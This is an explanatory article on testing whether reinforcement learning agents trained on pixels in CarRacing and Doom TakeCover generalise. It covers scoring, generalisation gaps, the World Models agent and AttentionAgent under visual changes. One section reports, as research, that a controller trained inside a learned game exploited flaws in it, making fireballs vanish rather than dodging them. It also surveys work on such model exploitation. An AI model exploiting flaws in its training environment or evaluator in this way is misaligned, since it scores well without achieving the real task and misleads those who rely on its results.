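# Testing whether agents trained on pixels generalise: modified racing and shooting games

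## The two games and what a generalisation test measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One run is an episode, and its total reward is the return, which in a game is the score. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to raise the average return. When an agent learns from pixels, its observation is the screen image, a grid of colour values with no separate list of where the road and enemies are. An image of 96 by 96 pixels in three colour channels holds 27,648 numbers, and the agent has to learn from reward alone which of them matter.

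Researchers long tested reinforcement learning agents in the same environment where they had trained them. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this as the usual practice with Atari games and MuJoCo robot simulations. They contrast it with supervised learning, where researchers would give little weight to a test on the training data. They cite policies that did badly after slight changes to the environment and others that failed on random seeds not used in training. (A seed is the number that fixes a random generator's output; a level seed fixes one level, such as one race track.) A generalisation test scores an agent under conditions different from those it trained under. Many of these tests use two small games, CarRacing and TakeCover, whose scores are hard to interpret without the rules.

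### CarRacing

Oleg Klimov's CarRacing shows a red car on a closed track from directly above. The agent receives a 96 by 96 colour image with indicators for speed, brakes, steering and rotation along the bottom. It controls steering, gas and brake, all as continuous values. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, the game's current documentation, warns players that the car is a powerful rear-wheel drive and that they should not accelerate and turn at the same time.

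The road consists of n tiles. The first visit to each tile earns 1000/n points, so a complete lap is worth 1000 points however long the track is, and every step costs 0.1 points. An episode ends when the car has visited all the tiles or after 1000 steps. For a car that has visited k tiles in t steps,

score = 1000 × k/n − 0.1 × t.

A full lap in 860 steps therefore earns 1000 − 86 = 914. A car that has not finished a lap when time runs out has lost 100 points over its 1000 steps, so a score of 646 means it collected 746 points' worth of tiles, or about 75% of the track. A car that never moves ends close to −100. In the current version, a car that strays far off the track also loses 100 points and its episode ends immediately, which makes low scores a little harder to convert into distance.

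The game counts as solved when an agent averages more than 900 over 100 consecutive episodes. By the formula, any complete lap within the time limit earns at least 900, so a lower score means the agent missed tiles. Scores above 900 differ only because of speed, and the documentation's example, a lap in 732 steps, scores 926.8. An agent therefore has very little room for error. If its clean laps take 860 steps, it can miss a tenth of the tiles in at most 12 of the 100 episodes and still pass.

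It is not hard to train a car to wobble round the track in CarRacing, which the documentation describes as the easiest control task to learn from pixels. Solving the task is harder because it takes a score of 900, which allows very few mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) note in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They list earlier scores of 343 for DQN and 591 and 652 for two versions of A3C (both standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms), and 838 for the best entry on the public leaderboard. Their own agent scored 906 and was, to their knowledge, the first to solve the task.

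### TakeCover and the ViZDoom platform

TakeCover is a scenario for the first-person shooter Doom. It runs on ViZDoom, a research platform that Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) built on a modernised open-source version of the 1993 game engine. Earlier research on shooting games had mostly given agents the positions of walls, items and enemies as data. ViZDoom gives them the screen buffer, the image a human player would see. Kempka and colleagues wanted a view closer to a mobile robot's than Atari games offer, since those games are flat and show the player from outside. They compared several shooter engines and chose Doom partly because it needs little computing power. At low resolution, the platform renders nearly 7000 frames per second on one processor core, compared with 35 per second in ordinary play. The engine can also wait for the agent's decision at each step. In that mode it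 runs deterministically, so researchers can reproduce an episode.

ViZDoom is useful for generalisation tests because researchers can build custom scenarios. With free editing tools, they can draw a map, choose what appears in it, and set the rewards and the conditions that end an episode. They can repaint or move a wall by editing a map file. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) describes another use of the platform, two contests held in 2016 and 2017 in which bots fought multi-player matches with the screen as their only source of information.

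TakeCover requires much less of the player than a match does. According to the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, the player starts at the centre of one long wall of a rectangular room. Monsters appear at random along the opposite wall and throw fireballs, and more arrive over time. The player cannot shoot and can move only left or right. The player earns one point for each step survived, and the episode ends when the player dies.

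The research papers use DoomTakeCover-v0, from ppaquette's set of Doom environments, *gym doom*. In this version, an episode also stops after 2100 steps, and an average above 750 steps over 100 episodes counts as solved. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) converts these figures to about 60 and 20 seconds of play, respectively. The current documentation gives time limits for many other scenarios but none for this one, so scores from a current installation may not have the same maximum.

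TakeCover scores are best compared with the score of a random policy, which Ha and Schmidhuber measured at 210 steps on average, or about six seconds of survival. An agent that scores 230 after a change to the room has therefore lost almost everything it learned, even though 230 is nearly a third of the 750 needed. Points also get harder to earn as the room fills with monsters, so going from 800 to 1000 takes more skill than going from 200 to 400.

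### Four ways in which a test can differ from training

CarRacing generates a random track for every episode, so an agent tested on 100 episodes will probably drive 100 tracks it has never driven before. Even the ordinary test for the 900 mark therefore measures some generalisation, but only to new tracks with the same colours, car and camera. In TakeCover, the monsters start in different places each episode, but the room always looks alike. An agent can pass either test with a policy that depends on the exact shade of the grass or the pattern of the floor.

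An environment can be split into four parts. The starting state, which includes the level, is where each episode begins. The rendering function turns the current state into an image, the dynamics determine which state follows from an action, and the reward function assigns points. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a new location changes the starting state, new weather or lighting changes what the cameras record, and a new road surface changes how the car responds to the wheel. For the two games, this division gives four kinds of split between training and testing.

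| Split | What differs in the test | In CarRacing | In TakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| New levels from the same generator | The particular level, of a kind that training also offered | Another random track | Monsters at other starting positions |
| New appearance | Only the rendering | Brown grass in place of green | Another floor texture |
| New layout or geometry | Shapes that the training generator does not produce | A much tighter hairpin | A pillar in the middle of the room |
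| New dynamics | The response of the game to the same actions | Less grip on the road | Faster fireballs |

New levels and new layouts both change the starting state, but only new levels could have come from the training generator, so only they share the training levels' distribution. Identifying the kind of test therefore requires knowing the training set as well as the test image. For example, CarRacing has an optional setting that recolours the track and background at every reset. This is a form of domain randomisation, which means varying such properties during training so that the agent does not come to rely on them. For an agent trained with the setting on, a new colour from the same range is another level from the same generator, while for an agent trained with it off, the same test is a change of appearance.

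A visual shift, or a change of appearance in the strict sense, alters how the game looks but not its rules, physics or rewards. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally as a shift in which training and test have the same underlying states, dynamics and reward function, and differ only in the function that renders a state as an image. It also proves that any resulting drop in score must come from how the policy responds to the new images.

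This definition doesn't require the new images to contain what a player needs, so a blank screen would satisfy it. When Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) altered both games in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, they added the condition that a modification should not change the core mission or remove critical information. Under this condition, a sufficiently flexible policy could in principle score as well as before, so a drop in score is a fair criticism of the agent. The distinction between changing the images and changing the task is not always sharp. One of their changes makes the walls in TakeCover higher, which alters the geometry of the room, but it is a visual shift for the purposes of control because the player can move exactly as far as before and the fireballs are as deadly.

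Tests that change several things at once are harder to interpret. If a new Doom map has new textures, a new floor plan and faster monsters, the test can't show how much each change contributed to a fall in score. But a car on a real road can meet rain, unfamiliar bends and worn tyres all at once, so mixed tests are useful after tests of single changes have found the weak points.

Most of the tests on these two games measure zero-shot transfer, in which the agent enters the changed environment with no further training. Kirk and colleagues also rule out using data from the test environment beforehand, which excludes methods that adapt to a sample of the new images. An agent may still have a memory and adjust its behaviour within an episode. Kirk and colleagues use such a strict rule because current algorithms often need too many trials, some of them dangerous, to learn in the real world, and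 because a policy that has to pass an expensive safety check before use would have to pass it again after every update.

### Visual overfitting

An invented example shows why new tracks are not enough. Suppose an agent trains on CarRacing, where the grass is always the same green, and learns to steer away from whichever side has more green close to the car. This works on every training track because green near the car means the edge of the road is near. A second agent learns to locate the border between the road and its surroundings, whatever their colours, and to keep the car midway between the borders. On any track with green grass, the two policies choose nearly the same actions and earn nearly the same reward, so training does not favour the second.

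Both agents average 910 on the ordinary test of 100 new tracks. When the grass is brown instead of green, the second agent drives as before, but the first detects no green on either side, so it gets no signal to steer and leaves the road at the first bend.

The first agent suffers from visual overfitting: it relies on details of the training images that do not matter to the task. The word "overfitting" usually suggests a model that has memorised its training examples, and that is not what happened here, since the agent drives well on tracks it has never met. The trouble is a regularity that held throughout training and that nothing in the game guarantees. More training tracks would not have removed it, because all of them would have had green grass. (More levels do help where the levels themselves differ in appearance, as they do in some other benchmarks.)

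Real agents are harder to diagnose than this one because their policies are long lists of numbers, and nobody can find a rule about green by reading them. Researchers instead gather indirect evidence by changing one thing in the image, keeping the game the same and looking at the score.

### The generalisation gap

The usual summary of such a comparison is the generalisation gap. Write J for the expected return of a policy, meaning its average score over all the episodes that a given set of conditions can produce. Then

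generalisation gap = J(train) − J(test).

Cherepanov and colleagues use the same formula with a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, but published scores for CarRacing and TakeCover are plain sums of rewards. Researchers can't compute J exactly, so they estimate it by averaging over a sample of episodes, typically 100. A test of appearance on CarRacing compares the average on one set of newly generated tracks in the original colours with the average on another set in the changed colours. The difficulty of unfamiliar tracks affects both averages equally, so the difference between them is due to the colours.

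A small gap can come from a good agent or a bad one. In an invented example, agent A averages 850 on the original graphics and 700 on the altered ones, a gap of 150, while agent B averages 60 and 40, a gap of 20. Judged by the gap alone, B generalises more than seven times as well. But if every episode runs the full 1000 steps, these scores mean that A still covers 80% of the track in the altered game, while B covers 14%, down from 16% in the original. B's gap is small because its score was low to begin with. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. In TakeCover, such a policy would score 210 steps however the game looked.

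The gap between training and test scores can be misread in other ways. If the test conditions happen to be easier than the training conditions, for example because the tracks have gentler bends, the gap can vanish or turn negative even if the agent generalises poorly. Gaps from different games also can't be compared, because 200 points is a fifth of the track in CarRacing but less than six seconds of survival in TakeCover.

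Kirk and colleagues nevertheless see a use for the gap. Suppose one algorithm has the higher test score and another the smaller gap. Someone about to use an agent in a third setting, different from both training and test, might choose the second, reasoning that its performance is less likely to differ from what training suggested. This argument assumes that the benchmark is only a stand-in for the place where the agent will work, and that the gap carries over from one change of setting to another. The second assumption would need its own evidence. If the test resembles the eventual use, the test score is the measure that matters. They recommend judging by the test score first and reporting the gap beside it, for instance to separate algorithms with nearly equal test scores. For the two games, it is safest to report both the training and test averages, so that readers can work out the gap.

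### What "±" stands for

Published scores often take the form 906 ± 21. In the older papers on these games, the number after the ± is usually the spread of scores across one trained agent's test episodes. Tang and colleagues, for example, report the average over 100 consecutive episodes and the standard deviation of the scores. This spread is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the average, but with 100 independent episodes the standard error of the average is only a tenth of the standard deviation.

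The spread of scores across tracks can distinguish agents with the same average, which is useful when testing them after a visual shift. An agent that covers about 75% of every CarRacing track averages around 650 with hardly any spread. Another that laps 74 of 100 tracks in 860 steps each and never moves on the other 26 also averages about 650, but with a standard deviation of roughly 445. The first agent is a slow or careless driver, while the second drives well but fails completely under some condition.

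In TakeCover, scores vary widely even for good agents. Tang and colleagues report 1125 ± 589 for their agent and 1092 ± 556 for that of Ha and Schmidhuber. They suspect the game's design is responsible, because a fireball outside the field of view can hit a player who is dodging another. The standard errors are about 59 and 56, so the difference of 33 points could easily be due to chance. In CarRacing, the corresponding scores are 914 ± 15 and 906 ± 21, with standard errors of 1.5 and 2.1, so the difference of 8 points is probably real for these two trained agents.

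Even if one agent really does score higher than another, the method that trained it may not be better. Training starts from random numbers, so running the same method again with a different training seed produces a different agent, which may drive better or worse. Testing one agent for a hundred episodes doesn't measure that variation. Kirk and colleagues describe reinforcement learning algorithms as brittle, with results that can change greatly with tuning and with the task. A fall from 900 to 200 after a change of colour is too large for episode-to-episode luck to explain, but a lead of 20 or 30 points for one method over another, with one trained agent each, is weak evidence that the method is better.

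## Training inside a learned imitation of TakeCover

The TakeCover agent that averaged 1092 steps had never trained on the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded a player moving at random, used the recordings to train a world model (neural networks that predict what the game will show next), and trained the agent inside those predictions. The experiment dates from 2018 and its networks are tiny by today's standards, but the paper gives both training and target scores for five versions of the learned game. Agents trained in two of those versions survived almost to the time limit there but did no better than random play in Doom itself.

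### The compressor, the predictor and the controller

The recordings cover 10,000 episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber first used the images to train a variational autoencoder, which they call V, for vision. Its encoder turns a frame of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours (12,288 numbers) into a code of 64 numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the frame from the code. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each of the 64 numbers, and the code is a random draw from these. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt frame, as well as codes that stray from a standard bell curve. The second penalty limits how much a code can hold, but makes the system more tolerant of slightly unrealistic codes, which the next network produces. V had no information about what matters for survival. It reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls but didn't reliably get the number of monsters right.

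The second network, M (for memory), is recurrent, which means it carries a running summary of what has happened so far, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. From the current code, the action and the hidden state, M predicts the next code and the probability that the player has died. If a monster sometimes throws a fireball and sometimes doesn't, a single best guess would average the two outcomes into a faint half-fireball that never occurs in Doom. M therefore describes each of the 64 numbers in the next code by a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own weight, mean and spread. To produce a next frame, a program picks one curve for each number, with probabilities given by the weights, and draws a value from it.

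Repeating this step produces a game. The controller, C, receives the sampled code and M's internal state and chooses an action, which goes back into M. The game ends when M's predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. The program never has to draw an image or run the Doom engine. C computes a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the code and the 1,024 numbers in M's internal state, then squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The action is left, stay or right, depending on which third of that range the result falls in. C has 1,088 weights, compared with about 4.4 million parameters in V and 1.7 million in M.

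The same design, with a 32-number code and 867 controller weights, scored 906 on CarRacing, although that controller trained in the real game. A controller that received V's code but not M's hidden state averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. Adding a layer of 40 units raised its average only to 788.

### Evolving the controller with CMA-ES

Neural networks usually learn from gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. An evolution strategy needs only the final score of each candidate. Ha and Schmidhuber used CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which keeps a bell-shaped cloud of possible weight settings. Each candidate is a random draw

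w = m + s × N(0, C),

where m is the centre of the cloud, s its overall size, and the covariance matrix C its shape (not to be confused with the controller).

In each generation, the algorithm drew 64 candidates and let each play 16 episodes with different seeds, for a total of 1,024 episodes. It then ranked the candidates by average score, moved the centre of the next generation towards the best, and spread the new candidates further in the directions where good ones lay. For instance, if stronger reactions to two inputs tend to help together, later candidates will vary both weights together. The controller is so small because the algorithm tracks these relationships between weights in a matrix, which has about 592,000 distinct entries for 1,088 weights and would be unmanageable for the millions of parameters in V or M.

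### Temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned game more or less random with one setting, the temperature τ. If a curve in the mixture has weight π and spread σ, sampling at temperature τ uses

new weight ∝ π^(1/τ), new spread = σ × √τ,

with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the program samples M's predictions as they are. Below 1, likely outcomes become likelier still and the noise shrinks, and above 1, rare outcomes become more common and the noise grows.

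Suppose M gives a 5% weight to the curve in which a monster throws a fireball and 95% to the one in which it doesn't. The chance of a fireball rises to about 7% at τ = 1.15 and about 9% at 1.30. It falls to 0.3% at 0.50 and to less than one in a trillion at 0.10.

### Scores in the learned game and in Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested each one over 100 episodes of the real game. The last column below gives the generalisation gap between the learned imitation and the real game.

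| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

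Controllers trained in the two games with the lowest temperatures survived for nearly the maximum of 2100 steps there, but for less than a tenth of that in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber write that the controller from the lowest-temperature game did worse than random play. The difference was only 17 steps, which could be chance with 100 episodes each, so it is safer to say that training did not improve the controller's play in Doom.

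The controller trained at temperature 1.15 beat the one trained at 1.00 by 224 steps, about three standard errors, so the difference is probably real for these two agents. But the table seems to include only one controller per temperature, and a new training seed might change which temperature works best. At 1.30 the average only just passes the 750-step mark, but the scores vary much less, which Ha and Schmidhuber attribute to less risky play. David Ha's notes on the released code, *world models experiments* (2018), give its temperature as 1.25, which is not in the table, so anyone repeating the experiment has to set the temperature by hand.

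### How the controller exploited the learned game

In some episodes of early trials, Ha and Schmidhuber saw the agent move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. This cannot happen in Doom, where a fireball keeps flying whatever the player does.

In the learned game, a fireball exists only as a pattern in M's codes and hidden state, and every action changes that state. M learned only from recordings of random movement, so a controller that moves in a long, regular pattern can take it to states unlike any in the recordings, where its predictions are unreliable. C also receives M's whole hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. CMA-ES selects controllers only by how long they survive, so one that erases fireballs can score as well as one that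 dodges them.

In the game with the lowest temperature, the agent didn't need this trick. The sampling never reached the curves in which fireballs form, so the monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did. Almost any policy survives such a game, so CMA-ES has nothing to select for.

A higher temperature makes the fireballs reappear and their paths less predictable. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of hidden states then tends to fail, and candidates that dodge the fireballs do better. With too much randomness, the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, and good moves become hard to tell from bad ones. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the choice of temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability.

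In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber also argue that the mixture of curves matters because it can represent distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or not firing. A reviewer of the shorter version, published at the NeurIPS conference, asked whether adding plain noise to a deterministic network would work as well. The published table doesn't include that comparison, so it supports adding randomness but doesn't show that a mixture works better than plain noise.

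*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the vanishing fireballs among 26 cases of unexpected machine behaviour. It distinguishes agents that exploit a badly chosen reward from agents that pursue a well-chosen reward by exploiting a flaw in the environment, and places TakeCover in the second group. Staying alive was the right goal, and a better reward function would not have helped.

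### What the table shows about transfer

A researcher who had only the training scores would have picked the worst controller. Those scores come from five different games, one for each temperature, so a high score may only mean that the game was easy. The learned game at 1.15 is harder than Doom, so its gap can be negative. Researchers had to test in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting, so the real game helped to choose the agent even though the controller never trained in it.

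The transfer is also not zero-shot in the strict sense that Kirk and colleagues use, because V and M had already learned from 10,000 episodes of the game used as the test. Nor do the 1092 steps measure how well the agent handles visual changes, because the room looked exactly as it had in those recordings. Training and test differed in their dynamics, meaning how the monsters and fireballs behaved. Tang, Nguyen and Ha later tested this kind of agent with altered walls and floors, and the next section gives the results.

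### Learned simulators since 2018

The problem now has a name, model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the fixed phrase to the period after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and gives it a formal definition. Write J_real(π) for the expected return of a policy π in the true environment and J_model(π) for its return in the learned one. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

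J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

The model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, possibly a policy that erases fireballs and one that dodges them. At τ = 0.10, the game is closer to what the paper calls a trivial model, in which all policies score the same.

The paper proves that, if the set of policies is rich enough, every model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies in the same order as in the real environment. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. The proof covers only environments with finitely many, fully visible states. The ranking reversals it guarantees may also be too small to matter.

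The paper gives a planning horizon that is safe from large reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what follows any action, the model and reality can't disagree by more than ε points each way as long as the horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ). As a rough illustration, with TakeCover's limit of 2100 steps as the horizon and reversals of up to 100 steps allowed, the guarantee requires δ below about 0.00002. A less accurate model may still work, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

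Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. Its predicted returns differed only slightly from the actual returns on the one task checked, swinging up a jointed pendulum, with three training seeds.

Robotics researchers have run into the TakeCover problem with much larger models. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train robot-arm policies inside a video generator that predicts the camera image after each action. During training, the success rate in the generated video could keep rising while the rate in the actual test environment lagged. As one remedy, they collect new episodes with the improved policy and retrain the generator on them, a loop that Ha and Schmidhuber already proposed for harder games.

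On two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the starting policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts. Training in a generator built from 1,500 of that policy's episodes raised this to 75.8%, and adding another 1,000 episodes from the same policy raised it only to 77.5%. When the extra 1,000 came from the improved policy instead, and so covered situations that policy gets into, success rose to 82.5%. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise describes a fixed simulator as failing most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

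A fixed simulator can still be useful. In *HaWMPO* (2026), which trains its simulator only once, policies averaged 63.7% on three sets of such tasks, 15.0 points above the policy they started from. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success in a learned simulator and on real robots, but this covers only six combinations of task and policy and was measured before any reinforcement learning in the simulator. Policies learn to exploit a simulator while being optimised against it, so good agreement beforehand doesn't rule out exploitation.

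The usual defence is to penalise the agent for entering states where the model is uncertain, or to keep its behaviour close to the recorded data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) take the second approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, an agent for the building game Minecraft. During practice in the learned game, a penalty keeps the agent's policy close to a frozen copy that imitates the recorded players. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

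Caution also keeps an agent from discovering good behaviour that the data lack. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the model instead. A judge compares two imagined episodes and picks the more physically realistic one, and the comparisons concentrate on places where the model is uncertain. The judge has to assess realism rather than success at the task, because otherwise it might prefer an agent that reaches the exit of a maze by passing through a wall. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. Learning a model from scratch this way takes about a million comparisons to match 1,000 recorded moves.

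## Six small changes to CarRacing and TakeCover

Tang and colleagues took agents trained on the original games and ran them, with no further training, in six altered versions, three of CarRacing and three of the Doom game TakeCover. The agents included their own AttentionAgent and Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models agent. No single change lowered AttentionAgent's score by more than 17%. The World Models agent lost about three quarters of its score in each altered version of TakeCover, which left it little better than random play.

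### The changes

Tang and colleagues required that a change neither alter the core task nor remove critical information, so they left the car's grip, the speed of the fireballs and the scoring as they were.

The colour change makes the road and the grass lighter or darker. At the start of each episode, the program draws two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It adds one to the road's colour and the other to the grass's, and the colours stay fixed until the episode ends. In *car racing*, part of the code for the modified games, Tang adds each number equally to the red, green and blue channels. The road therefore stays grey and the grass always has 0.4 more green than red or blue, so the border between them never disappears.

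The same code doesn't change the red and white markers on sharp bends or the grid of lighter squares that covers a quarter of the ground. These squares are barely visible against the original grass but stand out when the grass is darkened, so the change adds a visible pattern as well as a new shade. The code also includes a variant that changes the hue by shifting each colour channel separately, but the published scores are for the version that changes only brightness.

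The second change to CarRacing adds black vertical bars along the left and right edges of the screen. Each is 75 pixels wide in a window 1000 pixels across, so together they cover 15% of the width. In the 96-pixel image the agent receives, each bar is about 7 pixels wide. The car stays in the middle of the image, so the bars mostly cover ground some distance from it.

The last change to CarRacing is a red blob that keeps a fixed position ahead of the car and to its right. Tang and colleagues put it on that side because the car drives round the loop anticlockwise, so a blob on the right covers less of the road. In the file *car dynamics*, Tang draws the blob as a square in the same red as the car's body, with sides longer than the car.

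Tang and colleagues describe the changes to TakeCover without giving measurements. One version has higher walls, another has a different floor texture, and the third has a blue blob with text on it in the upper part of the screen, where it covers nothing the player needs.

### How AttentionAgent works

People who concentrate on a demanding task can miss things in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Tang and colleagues wanted an agent with a similar limitation. At each step, AttentionAgent selects ten small parts of the image, and the network that chooses the action receives no information about the rest.

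The agent first shrinks the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across it in steps of 4. The window fits in 23 positions across and 23 down, which gives 529 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. With three colour channels, each patch holds 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

Two small sets of weights then turn each patch into two lists of four numbers, its key and its query. Write X for the table of all patches, with 529 rows and 147 columns, and W_k and W_q for the two sets of weights. The agent computes

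A = softmax( (X W_k)(X W_q)ᵀ / √147 ).

The product compares the key of every patch with the query of every patch and gives a 529 by 529 table of about 280,000 numbers. Dividing by √147, which is about 12, stops the numbers from getting too large just because a patch contains many pixels. In each row, the softmax replaces every number z with e^z and then divides by the row's new total, so that the entries are positive and add up to 1.

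Tang and colleagues interpret each row as one patch's vote, divided among all 529 patches, including itself. The sum of a column is then the number of votes one patch receives. Suppose an image had only three patches, one showing the border of the road and two showing plain grass. If the border patch gives 0.6 of its vote to itself and 0.2 to each grass patch, and each grass patch gives 0.8 to the border and 0.1 to each grass patch, including itself, the border receives 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.2 votes and each grass patch receives 0.4.

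AttentionAgent keeps the ten patches with the most votes. It discards their contents and gives the controller only the coordinates of their centres, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The controller therefore receives 20 numbers at each step. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network with only 16 units. Because it is recurrent, it can track how a fireball's position changes.

AttentionAgent has 3,667 weights, with 592 each for the keys and the queries and 2,483 for the controller. The World Models agent has about 4.7 million. The third CarRacing agent in the comparison, trained with a method called PPO, has 445,955, about 120 times as many as AttentionAgent. Tang and colleagues claim that their agent needs at least 1000 times fewer weights than existing methods, which is true for World Models but not for the PPO agent.

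Gradient-based training does not suit this design because the list of ten patches does not change smoothly with the weights. A small change in a weight usually leaves the list as it was, and occasionally swaps one patch for another. Tang and colleagues instead used CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Ha and Schmidhuber used for their controller. Each generation had 256 candidates, and each candidate played 16 episodes of CarRacing or 5 of TakeCover. CMA-ES evolved the weights that choose the patches together with the controller, using only the game score.

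An agent can dodge fireballs even though its controller receives positions without any description of what is there, because the voting weights favour certain kinds of patch. A position on the list therefore implies something about its contents. Tang and colleagues checked this over 20 test episodes. The patches with the most votes showed the red and white markers at bends in CarRacing and fireballs in TakeCover. Patches near the edge of the top 5% showed road borders or wall texture, and those with almost no votes were mostly featureless.

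In CarRacing, most of the chosen patches lie on the left border of the road, and before a turn they shift to the bend ahead. In TakeCover, some of the ten patches lie on the information panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait of the player's character. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as fixed reference points for judging how far away the fireballs are.

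The ranking step plausibly explains why AttentionAgent tolerates small visual shifts. In the three-patch example, suppose darker grass changes the votes to 1.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The border still comes first, so a controller that receives only the position of the top patch gets the same input. The protection ends when an irrelevant patch gains enough votes to enter the list, because the controller then treats its position like any other. The next section describes backgrounds on which this happens.

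### Scores in the altered games

The comparison on CarRacing includes two further agents. One has the same architecture as World Models, but Risi and Stanley's genetic algorithm (GA) trained all its parts together to improve the game score. A genetic algorithm repeatedly copies the better candidates with random changes. The other learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient-based method. Tang and colleagues had trouble finding CarRacing solutions to compare with, so they used the better of two PPO solutions they found online, both of which scored between 800 and 900. Neither PPO nor the plain genetic algorithm did well on the original TakeCover, so World Models is the only other agent compared there.

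Tang and colleagues tested each agent for 100 episodes per condition. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across episodes, and the percentages are changes from the agent's score in the original game.

| CarRacing | Original | Colour change | Vertical bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 (−5%) | 900 ± 35 (−2%) | 898 ± 53 (−2%) |
| World Models | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 (−27%) | 166 ± 137 (−82%) | 446 ± 299 (−50%) |
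| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 (−49%) | 675 ± 254 (−21%) | 833 ± 135 (−3%) |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 (−42%) | 615 ± 217 (−29%) | 855 ± 172 (−1%) |

| TakeCover | Original | Higher walls | New floor texture | Hovering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 (−17%) | 1120 ± 613 (0%) | 1035 ± 627 (−8%) |
| World Models | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 (−75%) | 218 ± 69 (−77%) | 240 ± 63 (−75%) |

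The World Models scores in the original games differ from those in the previous section (906 and 1092) because Tang and colleagues reran the agent with the released code. In TakeCover the two averages differ by 133 steps, which chance could explain with 100 episodes each.

The percentages make the collapse in TakeCover look smaller than it was. A random policy survives for 210 steps, so only 749 of the World Models agent's original 959 steps came from learning. With higher walls, it lost 716 of those 749 steps, or 96%. By the same calculation, AttentionAgent lost 21% with higher walls and 10% with the text.

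In CarRacing, the vertical bars lowered World Models' score the most, to an average of 166. If the episodes ran the full 1000 steps, the car covered about 27% of the track on average. The bars change only the edges of the image, and AttentionAgent's score dropped by just 14 points when they were added.

The blob lowered PPO's score by 10 points, AttentionAgent's by 16 and the genetic algorithm's by 26, which does not fit Tang and colleagues' conclusion that AttentionAgent generalises well while the others fail. AttentionAgent still scored highest with the blob, because it had also scored highest on the original track. Its clearest advantage over PPO and the genetic algorithm was on the colour change, where both their scores fell by more than 40%.

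The standard deviations help to explain those losses. PPO averaged 505 on the recoloured tracks, with a standard deviation of 464. CarRacing scores run from about −100 to a little over 900, so the standard deviation cannot be much above 500 when the average is 505. PPO must therefore have driven very well in many episodes and hardly at all in many others. The program draws new colours for each episode, so PPO could probably cope with some shades and not others. A plot of score against the two random numbers would show which shades, but the published table averages over all of them.

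AttentionAgent did better in TakeCover than in CarRacing, relative to the score at which each game counts as solved. It stayed above TakeCover's threshold of 750 steps in all three altered rooms. On the altered CarRacing tracks it averaged 866, 900 and 898, so it did not clearly exceed that game's threshold of 900 on any of them.

### Why the World Models agent fails

Tang and colleagues blame the encoder, which was trained only to reconstruct images and so probably stores details that do not matter to the task. The floor fills much of the Doom screen and a distant fireball fills only a few pixels, so an encoder can reduce its reconstruction error more by storing the floor accurately than by storing the fireball.

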